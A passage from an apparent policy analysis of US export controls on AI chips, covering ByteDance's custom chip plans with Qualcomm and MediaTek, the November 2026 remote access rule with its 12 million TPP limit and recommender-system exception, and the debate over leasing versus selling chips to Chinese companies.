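To estimate the number of transistors, the factory can multiply the die's area by the most transistors its process can fit in a square millimeter. This tends to overstate the number, so in close cases the factory can use design software to count the transistors in the layout file. If the invented chip's process fits 130 million transistors per square millimeter, the small version has about 21 billion and passes easily. The slower and larger version has about 98 billion, so the factory would have to treat it as a top-tier AI chip unless an approved or authorized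 designer vouched for it, even though it is outside both tiers of 3A090.

Large server CPUs have the same problem, because many have far more than 35 billion transistors but few are fast enough at AI arithmetic to reach the thresholds. Even if ByteDance's planned CPU falls below the 3A090 thresholds, its treatment under the rules could therefore still depend on who designs it.

### Qualcomm, MediaTek and the meaning of "designer"

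Qualcomm and MediaTek are among the 33 approved designers that BIS named in January 2025. So are Marvell and Broadcom, ByteDance's earlier partner. In choosing them, US officials considered each company's record on export controls, its ownership and its ability to prevent misuse. *ByteDance Nears MediaTek ASIC Deal* (Prior, 2026) reported that ByteDance was close to a deal with MediaTek in October. Switching from Qualcomm to MediaTek would make no difference under this part of the rule.

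Authorized designers have a more temporary status. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that cooperate with the United States on export controls, and they cannot be located in a D:5 country or have a parent based in one. They must also give the factory information about themselves, which the factory passes on to BIS every quarter. The factory fills in a vetting form with details such as whether the designer lacks a website, whether its order is too big for a company of its size, and whether any other party to the transaction is headquartered in a D:5 country.

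Authorized designer status was due to become much harder to get in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, a company counts as authorized only if it has applied for full approval, and only for 180 days after applying. A young design company in Taiwan that wanted to work for ByteDance would soon need either the bureau's approval or a chip with few enough transistors.

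ByteDance cannot obtain either status because its headquarters are in Beijing. BIS explained that Chinese companies might face significant pressure to give factories false information to get restricted chips made.

It is less clear who counts as the designer when ByteDance supplies the design and Qualcomm turns it into a chip. The January 2025 rule added definitions of a factory, a packaging company and several technical terms, but not of a designer.

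The case for Qualcomm is that the rule is mainly meant to get a reliable statement of the chip's performance. Qualcomm would turn ByteDance's code into a physical layout, add its own connection circuits and test the samples. It would then know the chip's TPP and density as well as anyone, and it would have a strong reason to report them honestly because BIS can suspend or revoke its approved status.

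The case for ByteDance is that the rule depends on who designed the chip, not who ordered it. BIS said it kept companies that have never designed or packaged a chip off its lists because they cannot attest to the performance of chips they did not work on. BIS was also trying to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries. If an approved company could vouch for any Chinese design it handled, the approved list would become a way around the presumption.

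Whether a custom chip falls under the rules may depend on how much of the work Qualcomm does. If Qualcomm designs a chip to ByteDance's requirements, it is clearly the designer. The finished in-house design in Bloomberg's report is harder to classify, since ByteDance's engineers wrote the logic and Qualcomm would do the rest. The case for treating Qualcomm as the designer is weakest if it does little of the engineering and mainly secures factory capacity. The CPU project that Chen described could come close to this. In that situation, a cautious factory might want written guidance from BIS before it accepts Qualcomm's datasheet.

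### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the options

The rule of 19 November 2026, best known for limiting remote access, also made the presumption harder to overcome. According to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the rule leaves fewer pathways for chip designers in places where advanced AI chips require a license. BIS wanted more oversight of companies that are from those places and use advanced factories in other countries.

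*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized. The options they lose depend on where they are located or where their ultimate parent is headquartered. Approved designers such as Qualcomm and MediaTek can still overcome the presumption with a datasheet.

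South Korea's chip industry noticed the change quickly because it packages chips for designers in many countries. 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the United States had sharply cut back the "fast track" through approved packagers to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. 이 also warned that Samsung's chip-making business and Korean packaging companies could suffer.

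Before the change, a factory could have made a ByteDance design with 25 billion transistors, sent it to an approved packager and relied on the packager's transistor count, even though the designer was Chinese. The designer's nationality now matters, and ByteDance can't avoid the rule by using a subsidiary. A ByteDance design team in Singapore has a parent company in Beijing, and Singapore is itself one of the five countries for which the rule introduced a license requirement.

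Before November, a small chip had a good chance of passing whether the factory regarded ByteDance or Qualcomm as the designer. Having Qualcomm regarded as the designer now matters more, so ByteDance has a stronger reason to let an approved company do more of the design work, although this costs more and leaves ByteDance with less control over its own chip.

The rule also affects where the companies can package their chips. Malaysia is a major packaging center, and shipping controlled chips there now generally requires a license. BIS has kept its Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which lets private companies outside the D:5 countries receive such chips to develop, produce or store them. For upper-tier chips, the January 2025 rule limited this exception to chips with an approved or authorized designer. If the factory treats ByteDance as the designer and cannot overcome the presumption,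 it also loses the exception.

### Where ByteDance could use the chips

Once the factory has overcome the presumption, Qualcomm should not need a license under 3A090 to sell ByteDance a chip below the thresholds, in China or abroad. ByteDance does not appear to be on the Entity List, and the headquarters test applies only to controlled chips. The remote access rule also covers only controlled chips, so a data center in Malaysia could run any number of chips below the thresholds for ByteDance.

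The chip could still need a license under an older rule, which covers many weaker chips if they are for a supercomputer in China. The EAR define a supercomputer by its combined speed at 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic and the space it occupies. An inference chip that works mainly in 8-bit numbers may add little to that speed, but the companies would have to check.

The bigger risk is a sudden change of policy. BIS can impose a license requirement on a company by letter, without amending the published thresholds. It did this to Nvidia in April 2025, in a letter covering the H20 and other chips with similar memory or connection bandwidth. A custom chip that combined a low TPP with very fast memory would risk the same treatment. Qualcomm might then be unable to deliver the chip to ByteDance, and nobody else could use it.

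**A chip above the thresholds, for use in China.** Qualcomm would need a license for a chip in the upper tier and would probably not get one. The lenient review introduced in January 2026 covers only chips already on sale in the United States, which excludes a chip made solely for ByteDance. It also caps sales of a chip to China at half of what the seller has shipped to US customers, so the cap for this chip would be zero.

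ByteDance would have a better chance of getting a license for the H200 than for the original version of the hypothetical chip, even though that chip has only about a quarter of the H200's TPP. Qualcomm could try to improve the chip's chances by selling it to American companies first, but it would then no longer be a custom chip for ByteDance. A lower-tier chip would have better prospects because Qualcomm could use the exception that requires only advance notice to BIS.

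If ByteDance itself bought chips above the thresholds, the headquarters test would require a license even for a site in Thailand or Finland. Applications for upper-tier chips would face a presumption of denial. For Thailand, a license is now also required because of the destination.

ByteDance could ask a cloud company to buy the chips and rent them to it, as it does with Nvidia's. This would be harder with a custom chip, because a chip designed for ByteDance's software has one obvious user, while a cloud company that buys Nvidia's B200s has many possible customers. Qualcomm would find it hard to deny knowing that the chips were for ByteDance, and the remote access rule requires a license above a set amount of computing power when the exporter has that knowledge.

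### The technology and services Qualcomm would provide

Qualcomm would send ByteDance information as well as chips, since engineers on both sides of a design project exchange layouts, test results and technical instructions. The EAR control technology for developing or producing a 3A090 chip under a separate entry, 3E001, so emailing a file to Beijing can require a license even if no chip is shipped.

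This control depends on the chip's classification. If the design stays outside 3A090, so does the technology specific to it, although some of Qualcomm's circuit blocks might fall under other entries. If the design exceeds the limits, Qualcomm may need a license long before any chips exist. ByteDance can send its own code to Qualcomm in California without a US export taking place, but Qualcomm is exporting when it sends back a corrected version.

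The companies would therefore have to settle the chip's TPP and density early. Designs often change, and a late decision to add arithmetic units could push the chip over the limit after Qualcomm had shared a good deal of technology. A sensible contract would cap TPP well below the threshold and let Qualcomm stop work if ByteDance asked for more.

Where the chip is made also matters. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) explained that section 744.23 of the EAR restricts supplying certain design software and technology to anyone known to be using it to design advanced chips for production in China. "Advanced" means roughly what it does in the foundry presumption (16/14 nanometers or below, or non-planar transistors), regardless of TPP. Another section restricts Americans from supporting the production of such chips at Chinese factories.

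Qualcomm can therefore help ByteDance design a modest video processor for TSMC to make in Taiwan, but it could need a license to help if it knew that a Chinese factory would make the same processor. ByteDance may own the logic and be free to take it elsewhere, but if the United States cut off its supply from Taiwan, it could not count on Qualcomm's help in moving production to a Chinese factory.

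## The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, ByteDance could use as many B200s as it liked outside China, as long as another company owned them. The remote access rule took away most of that freedom. BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department used a 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act, to skip the usual round of public comment on the 132-page rule. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027 but must comply in the meantime.

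The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's terminology. It refers to the same chips as earlier rules.

### How section 744.24 works

The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, controls hardware according to what its owner will do with it. It does not make remote access an export, and Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows BIS's old position without entirely overturning it. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. As in the headquarters test, this includes companies whose ultimate parent is located there, so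 ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary Spring counts as a Chinese customer.

The requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction, and the EAR define knowledge broadly. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. After The Wall Street Journal's report of March 2026, no supplier could plausibly claim not to know who would use Aolani's new racks in Malaysia. Aivres, as the exporter of the servers, would probably be responsible for the license for those racks, but Nvidia could not sell Aivres the chips if it knew that an unlicensed export would follow.

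The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so a data center can come under it without signing a contract with ByteDance. If Aolani rented its cluster to a broker in Dubai and the broker rented it to ByteDance, ByteDance would have indirect access. The rule also covers computing "for" a Chinese company, which could include a contractor that trains a model on ByteDance's behalf and delivers the finished file.

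**Changes of use.** Suppose a Thai cloud company bought B200s in 2025 for local banks, lost those customers and offered the chips to ByteDance in 2027. The company would need a license because the change of user counts as a transfer, even though nobody would ship anything and the original exporter would have had no reason for suspicion. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale.

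**No minimum US content.** The EAR's usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of controlled American parts, typically 25% or less of their value, does not apply here. If a foreign manufacturer builds controlled American chips into a larger system, the chips remain subject to section 744.24, and sellers further along the supply chain cannot rely on the exemption once they know of a forbidden use. This makes little difference to an Nvidia server, since the chips account for most of its price. It matters more for a product such as a prefabricated data hall, where a few racks of controlled chips might be a small part of the total cost.

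The rule seems to leave two gaps. It applies when someone exports or reexports chips or transfers them within a foreign country, so it would not cover chips that stay in the United States. On that reading, ByteDance could still rent B200s in Texas, although older restrictions on helping military users would apply. The rule also abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on exporting the most powerful models, so ByteDance can still train a model lawfully abroad and copy it to Beijing.

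### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The limit applies to the combined TPP of the chips that a Chinese company can use. For each kind of chip, the number that fits under it is 12 million divided by the TPP of one chip:

- H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so the 758th chip crosses the limit
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3, so the 334th chip crosses it

The H100 has the same arithmetic speed as the H200, and therefore the same TPP. In January 2025, the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, which implies nearly the same TPP for a typical advanced chip. The limit for remote access is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule set as its ceiling for small purchases, which US officials considered harmless.

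In practice a data center can give ByteDance four NVL72 racks without a license but not five. The reported and hypothetical clusters compare with the limit as follows:

| Cluster | B200s | Aggregate TPP (millions) | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four NVL72 racks | 288 | 10.4 | 0.9 |
| Five NVL72 racks | 360 | 13.0 | 1.1 |
| Nscale's cluster in Norway | 2,304 | 82.9 | 6.9 |
| Indonesian cluster under discussion in March 2026 | 7,000 | 252 | 21 |
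| Aolani's Malaysian cluster as planned | 36,000 | 1,296 | 108 |

These totals are slightly low for the Malaysian cluster, because Nvidia rates the B200s in an NVL72 rack a little faster than those in ordinary servers. The higher rating would raise each chip's TPP to about 40,000 and the whole cluster's to 120 times the limit, though four racks would still fall under the limit.

A cluster just below the limit is small by 2026 standards but can still be useful. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed. At that rate, 757 H100s would need about five months. The limit is on TPP, which measures speed, so a customer could run a small cluster for years without exceeding it.

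The Bureau of Industry and Security says the license requirement targets computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models, so a Malaysian cluster that only served users of ByteDance's chatbot Dola would also need a license.

### Why splitting a cluster would not help much

At 333 B200s per site, ByteDance would need 109 data centers to hold the 36,000 chips. The rule addresses this kind of split by adding together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so the buildings can be in different countries.

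Training one model across several sites would almost certainly link them. Inference is easier to divide, but a company that serves a chatbot from many sites normally replicates the model at each one and uses load balancing to send each request to a site with spare capacity. ByteDance might avoid a link by running a different service at each site, with its own users and no shared traffic, but it would lose much of the benefit of a large cluster.

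The outcome is less clear when different companies own the sites. If ByteDance rented four racks from each of ten providers and connected them itself, the racks would work as a unified whole, but each provider might know only about its own four. A provider without knowledge of the rest would not need a license. But ByteDance would be causing its suppliers to break the rule, which is itself an offense under the EAR.

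Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and it identifies the limit and the method of aggregation as subjects for public comments. It is unclear whether two Chinese customers count together, for example if a data center rents four racks to ByteDance and four to Tencent. The bureau's introduction refers to access for "an entity", which suggests a separate limit for each, while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". A cautious operator would add the two together and apply for a license.

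### The license requirement for five countries

The rule also restricts where advanced AI chips can go, regardless of who will use them. Exporters now need a license to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Four of the countries BIS chose are among ByteDance's main locations outside China, and the company was in talks for more capacity in the fifth, Indonesia. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

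Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this country requirement if the seller reports the transactions. The reports are monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in the five countries, since Oracle can add B200s in Malaysia without waiting for BIS and Aolani cannot.

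The exemption does not free Oracle to rent those B200s to ByteDance. It applies only to the country requirement, whereas section 744.24 applies to data centers "wherever located" and depends on the customer. A company shipping new B200s would have to check both, as in these examples, which assume that the Chinese customer uses more than 12 million TPP for general AI work:

| Owner and place | Customer | License because of the country? | License because of the customer? |
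|---|---|---|---|
| Aolani, Malaysia | ByteDance | Yes | Yes |
| Aolani, Malaysia | US AI company | Yes | No |
| Oracle, Malaysia | ByteDance | No, if the seller reports | Yes |
| Nscale, Norway | ByteDance | No | Yes |
| Aolani, Philippines | Philippine ministry | No | No |

The country requirement therefore hurts Aolani even if it gives up ByteDance as a customer. Aolani now needs licenses for the Malaysian share of the 22,000 GPUs it planned to install in early 2027, including any chips intended for American clients such as FriendliAI. The Philippine site has become more valuable because the Philippines is not on the list.

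The requirement also covers transfers within the five countries. If Aolani could not repay a loan and its bank seized the racks, the bank would need a license to sell them to another Malaysian company. Selling them to an American company would be easier. This gives lenders another reason to hesitate, besides the rule on Chinese customers.

Some early coverage confused the two requirements. Johnson described the rule as restricting shipments to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes, but exporters already needed licenses for those shipments. The new restriction applies to data centers anywhere else that serve customers from those countries.

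### The exception for recommendation systems

Section 744.24 has an exception that seems to fit TikTok. The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's reason is that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as training and running advanced models.

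The bureau puts the phrase in quotation marks, which the EAR normally use for defined terms. A system therefore has to fit the definition to qualify, and calling it a recommender in the contract is not enough. The stated reason also suggests that the exception covers a kind of work rather than a kind of company, so ByteDance would get no general exemption for being in social media.

The exception is generous in the simplest case. If ByteDance rents 2,000 B200s in Norway and uses them only to choose videos for TikTok users, the cluster's owner should not need a license, even though it is six times over the limit.

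The exception is less useful for the data centers ByteDance is building for itself, because it belongs to section 744.24. If ByteDance bought B200s for Pecém, it would need a license under both the headquarters test and the new requirement for Brazil, whatever it used the chips for. Bloomberg suggested that an exemption could cover Pecém's cheaper technology. That is right if it means chips below the 3A090 thresholds, but the new requirement does not cover those chips anyway. The bureau's description of the rule includes only one exemption from the country requirement, for American companies.

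Together, the two exemptions appear to give ByteDance a lawful option in Brazil and Southeast Asia. An American cloud company could install B200s there, have its supplier file the monthly reports, and rent the chips to TikTok only for recommendations. ByteDance could then move its own, less powerful chips from recommendations to AI work, so the exemptions might indirectly help its AI business.

### Clusters that do both kinds of work

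Suppose ByteDance leases 20 NVL72 racks in Norway and uses 16 for TikTok's recommendations and four to train a language model. The whole cluster has a TPP of about 52 million, more than four times the limit. If recommendation work does not count toward the total, only the four training racks count, at about 10 million, and the owner needs no license. If the exception covers only data centers that do nothing but recommendation work for Chinese customers, the owner needs a license for the entire lease because of the four training racks.

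The bureau's wording fits the more lenient interpretation slightly better, since it exempts systems and functions rather than buildings. But the license requirement depends on a data center's total computing power, which a stricter official could use to argue the opposite. The owner could reduce the risk by putting the four racks on a separate network, with separate records, so that it could show BIS what each group of chips was for.

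Moving racks from one job to the other is more clearly a problem. B200s are general-purpose chips, so ByteDance could use all 20 racks to recommend videos during the day, then load different software and train a model on them at night. According to Morrison Foerster, the provision on changes of use applies when chips go from a permitted use to giving a Chinese company access above the limit. The owner would therefore need a license before the first night's training, even though the daytime use was exempt.

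The most difficult cases are models that serve both purposes. Recommendation systems used to be different from chatbots, but companies now build language models into them. In 2024, ByteDance's researchers described a system in which one language model condenses the description of each item and another predicts what the user will want next. Running a finished model like this inside TikTok looks like part of a recommender system. Training a large general model to understand video is different, because ByteDance could also use it in Doubao or Seedance. Given the reason for the exception, BIS would probably treat that training as ordinary AI work, even if TikTok was the first product to use the model.

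A cloud company also has to find out what its customer is doing. Providers often cannot see their customers' programs, but different workloads produce different patterns of activity. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips working in sync for weeks, whereas recommendation involves many small, separate requests that rise and fall with the number of people using the app. Nscale's loan from Macquarie already requires it to monitor Spring's use of its chips. An owner that relies on the exception would be wise to do the same, since a signed promise from ByteDance would not help much if the network traffic contradicted it.

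### Existing leases and the deadline of 17 February 2027

Data centers that were already providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP before the rule was published have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a license if they want to continue. This grace period covers only services that had already begun, so a contract for racks that Aolani had not yet installed would not qualify, and Aolani's supplier needs a license before shipping them. A separate 30-day allowance covers certain shipments that were already on their way.

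Nscale's Norwegian cluster is the clearest example of an existing lease over the limit, if ByteDance still uses all 2,304 chips. Aolani's B200s would also exceed the limit if at least 334 were running for ByteDance by November. Its older H100s may exceed it too. Aolani had about $100 million of hardware in March, enough for perhaps 2,500 H100s with their servers, and ByteDance would stay under the limit only if it used fewer than a third of them. An owner that does not want to apply can also reduce ByteDance's share to four racks.

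The owner must have the license by the deadline, and applying by then is not enough. Under a 1995 executive order, US agencies have 90 days to decide an ordinary export application or refer the dispute to a higher level, and BIS can pause that period while it waits for information. An owner who applied on the first day could therefore still lack a license when the deadline arrives.

#### How BIS will judge applications

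The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, whereas ByteDance would face a presumption of denial if it tried to buy the same chips for Malaysia. The more lenient policy makes some sense because a foreign owner can monitor ByteDance's use and cut off its access, which nobody could do if ByteDance owned the hardware.

Under a case-by-case policy, officials can still refuse every applicant, and the rule's stated purpose is to "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models. A lease for training ByteDance's next large model is close to the main thing the rule is meant to prevent. A lease for running Dola for users in Europe might have a better chance of approval, particularly if the owner agreed to monitor the work and report to BIS.

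The January 2026 rule on H200s, published in the Federal Register, gives some idea of what officials consider acceptable. It includes screening against unauthorized remote access and excludes chips as powerful as the B200. If BIS takes a similar view of leases, data centers with H100s and H200s will have a better chance of approval than those with Blackwell chips. It would be inconsistent for the US government to refuse ByteDance H100s in Malaysia while licensing H200s for it in China, but neither rule obliges BIS to follow this approach.

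#### What happens to data centers that do not comply

A data center that carries on without a license after 17 February will "face future export restrictions". The phrase probably reflects a weakness in BIS's legal position. If the chips are already in the building and the customer stays the same, nobody is exporting or transferring anything, so it is unclear what the license would authorize. But BIS can still deny the owner more chips. That could be worse than a fine for Aolani, which needs Nvidia's next products to stay in business, though it matters less to an owner that has paid off its H100s and has no plans to expand.

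Unlicensed shipments and changes of use after 19 November are ordinary violations of the EAR and carry the penalties in the 2018 Act. A civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $5 billion for $2.5 billion of hardware. Criminal penalties for willful violations include up to 20 years in prison.

Under the rule, BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. These countries could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Import restrictions are an unusual threat in an export control rule, and they would be serious for Malaysia and Thailand, which sell a large share of their electronics to the United States. BIS may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily cut them off from US exports.

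### The dispute over earlier leases

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access before November 2026. The firm advises operators to reassess their enforcement risk, which suggests that the US government does not regard all of those arrangements as lawful.

The best argument against the earlier leases probably rests on the word "for". The headquarters test has long required a license for advanced chips "for" companies with Chinese parents, and the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control a "logical extension" of that requirement. If a cloud company bought 2,304 chips because ByteDance had agreed to rent all of them, an official could say that the exporter had shipped the chips for ByteDance. The argument would be weaker if ByteDance were one of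 the cloud company's hundreds of customers.

The opposing case is stronger because it rests on BIS's own opinions about cloud computing since 2009. Congress seems to have read the law the same way. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, arguing that the existing controls did not apply to it, and the House passed the bill. Neither the bill nor the new section of the EAR would have been necessary for large dedicated clusters if the headquarters test had already covered them.

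Six months earlier, in its guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) had said that bona fide data center operators who were otherwise complying with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of that guidance "until further notice". The guidance was about purchases, not leases, and did not declare any lease legal. But an operator could reasonably have read it as a sign that BIS did not intend to shut down existing clusters.

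A court would probably be reluctant to let the government punish companies for relying on its own published opinions. But BIS generally has five years to bring a case, so it could still bring one over the lease of H100s that ByteDance began with Aolani in February 2025 until at least 2030. The uncertainty also makes it riskier to comply with the new deadline, because a data center that applies for a license by 17 February has to tell BIS that it has been supplying a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP. If BIS believes the original shipment was illegal, the application gives it much of the evidence.

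### The objection that BIS did not write the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. Stan's article quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

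Other departments often influence export controls, but Treasury mainly handles finance and sanctions, and agencies do not normally announce that someone else drafted their regulations. A quarrel that began the week before helps explain the wording. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reported that President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments replied in a joint statement that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

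Commerce was also involved. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that the department was finalizing the rule, which could help it answer its critics. Both accounts can be true if Treasury and the National Security Council wrote or rewrote the text and Commerce prepared it for publication.

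A court probably would not strike down the rule over who wrote it. BIS issued it under the Commerce Secretary's legal authority, and the 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from ordinary court review. Authorship could matter more in how the rule is applied, because BIS officials will have to decide what counts as a linked data center or a commercial recommender system, and they may not have chosen either term. If they thought the rule went too far, they could use case-by-case review to soften it, at least until Treasury objected.

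### Reactions from the companies and countries affected

Neither ByteDance nor Aolani appears to have commented publicly on the rule by early December 2026. Both have reasons to stay quiet while license applications are possible. If ByteDance complained about losing its clusters, it would confirm how much it had been using them, and Aolani has already told The Wall Street Journal that it fully complied with the earlier rules. The clearest reaction so far has come from the banks that stopped work on Aolani's $480 million loan and reopened their reviews of the Brazilian loan.

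Singapore, one of the five countries, had come under pressure before the rule appeared. In the preceding week, its government confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia, ABC News reported. Singaporean officers had also joined US agents in checking Megaspeed's premises in 2025. Both countries were listed despite Singapore's cooperation and Malaysia's own permit requirement for AI chips.

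## The arguments over closing these routes

ByteDance's leases of foreign-owned chips appear to have been lawful until November 2026, and its custom chips may turn out to be lawful too. Senators, chip companies, policy researchers and the Chinese government disagree about whether the United States should allow such arrangements. Most of the argument so far has been about leasing.

### The case for treating access like possession

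A company that leases B200 chips in Malaysia can train the same model as a company that owns them in Beijing, and it can copy the trained model home in minutes. If the controls are meant to limit what Chinese companies can train, they fail when those companies can rent restricted chips abroad. In March 2026, TechRepublic cited the Malaysian lease when it warned that controls on shipments might slow Chinese AI less than policymakers intend.

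Leading members of both US parties want stricter controls. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, told a hearing on 3 December that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. "This cannot be tolerated," he said (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk".

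The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) described cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for buyers trying to get around the controls on physical chips. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries. A company renting out computing power in Malaysia may not be able to tell whether a customer's model will be used in a shopping app or a weapons program.

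However, renting differs from owning because the owner of a rented cluster can monitor the work and end the lease. If ByteDance owned chips in Beijing, it could lend them to anyone, including the Chinese military, and the US government might never know. The type of work also matters. A cluster that runs a chatbot for users in Europe adds little to China's ability to train new models, so the argument for treating access like possession is strongest for large training clusters.

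### The case for renting instead of selling

Some researchers who oppose selling advanced chips to China have argued for renting them out. *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed renting as a permanent way to keep the US lead. It responded to President Trump's announcement that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Just Security, a law and policy site, also recommended renting out computing power, because renting earns money and lets the United States keep some influence over the customer.

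The reasoning is that a buyer can use a chip for years, whatever happens between the US and China, while a renter can use it only as long as the owner agrees. If relations collapsed, ByteDance would keep the H200s it had bought but could immediately lose access to the B200s it rents.

The main weakness of this argument is that ending a lease does not take back models the customer has already trained. The landlord also has to be willing to end the lease. Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and a small company such as Aolani could hardly repay its lenders if it cut off its main tenant. The US government would have more influence over an American landlord, so the case for renting is stronger for ByteDance's leases with Oracle than for those with Aolani.

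Until November 2026 the US government also lacked a clear legal power to compel foreign companies that rent out computing power to act. The remote access rule gives it some control, because BIS can attach conditions to the leases it licenses. If BIS approves leases with monitoring, the result will be close to what advocates of renting wanted, but if it refuses nearly all of them, American officials will have given up the leverage that leases offered.

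### Revenue and the push toward Huawei

Nvidia has defended sales to foreign clouds partly because they bring money to the United States, which helps pay for the next generation of chips. How much Nvidia would lose without Chinese tenants depends on demand from other buyers. If Nvidia can sell every B200 it makes, a cancelled order from Aolani costs it little, but in a slump the loss would be much larger.

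Nvidia had already begun to pull back from Chinese rentals before the rule came out. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company was holding its cloud partners to a 51% quota for non-Chinese business. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to install software that can track their processors for US government audits, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia may have decided that its Chinese rental business was not worth a conflict with the US government.

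A more serious objection is that closing the route will push Chinese companies toward Huawei. Developers have spent nearly two decades building on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and code written for CUDA is hard to move to other chips. CNAS (2025) granted that this argument for selling to China has "some merit", because reliance on CUDA makes each dollar of AI investment more likely to go to American companies. If ByteDance can't use Nvidia chips, its engineers will have to adapt more of their code to Chinese ones. That work would improve the software for Chinese chips, and other Chinese companies could then benefit from it.

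The usual reply is that Huawei cannot make enough chips to take advantage. It depends on SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer that cannot buy the best foreign equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's output: 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027 as Nvidia made more and faster chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar estimate of less than 4% for 2026, and about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

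Those percentages compare Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales. Inside China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That supports the warning that controls would help Huawei, although the Chinese government has also been pressing companies to buy domestic chips.

Closing the route would push ByteDance toward Huawei, but this drawback would probably be slow to appear. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, ByteDance's extra demand will lengthen the queue or raise prices without producing many more chips soon. Over several years, ByteDance's money and software could help Huawei more.

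Chinese developers have so far relied heavily on American hardware, using it to train 100 of 103 Chinese AI models from a single year, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*. Supporters of sales can cite that figure as proof that CUDA keeps developers using Nvidia's chips. But this reliance did not stop Chinese companies from building strong competitors to American models, which the controls are supposed to slow.

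### Objections from Beijing and doubts about enforcement

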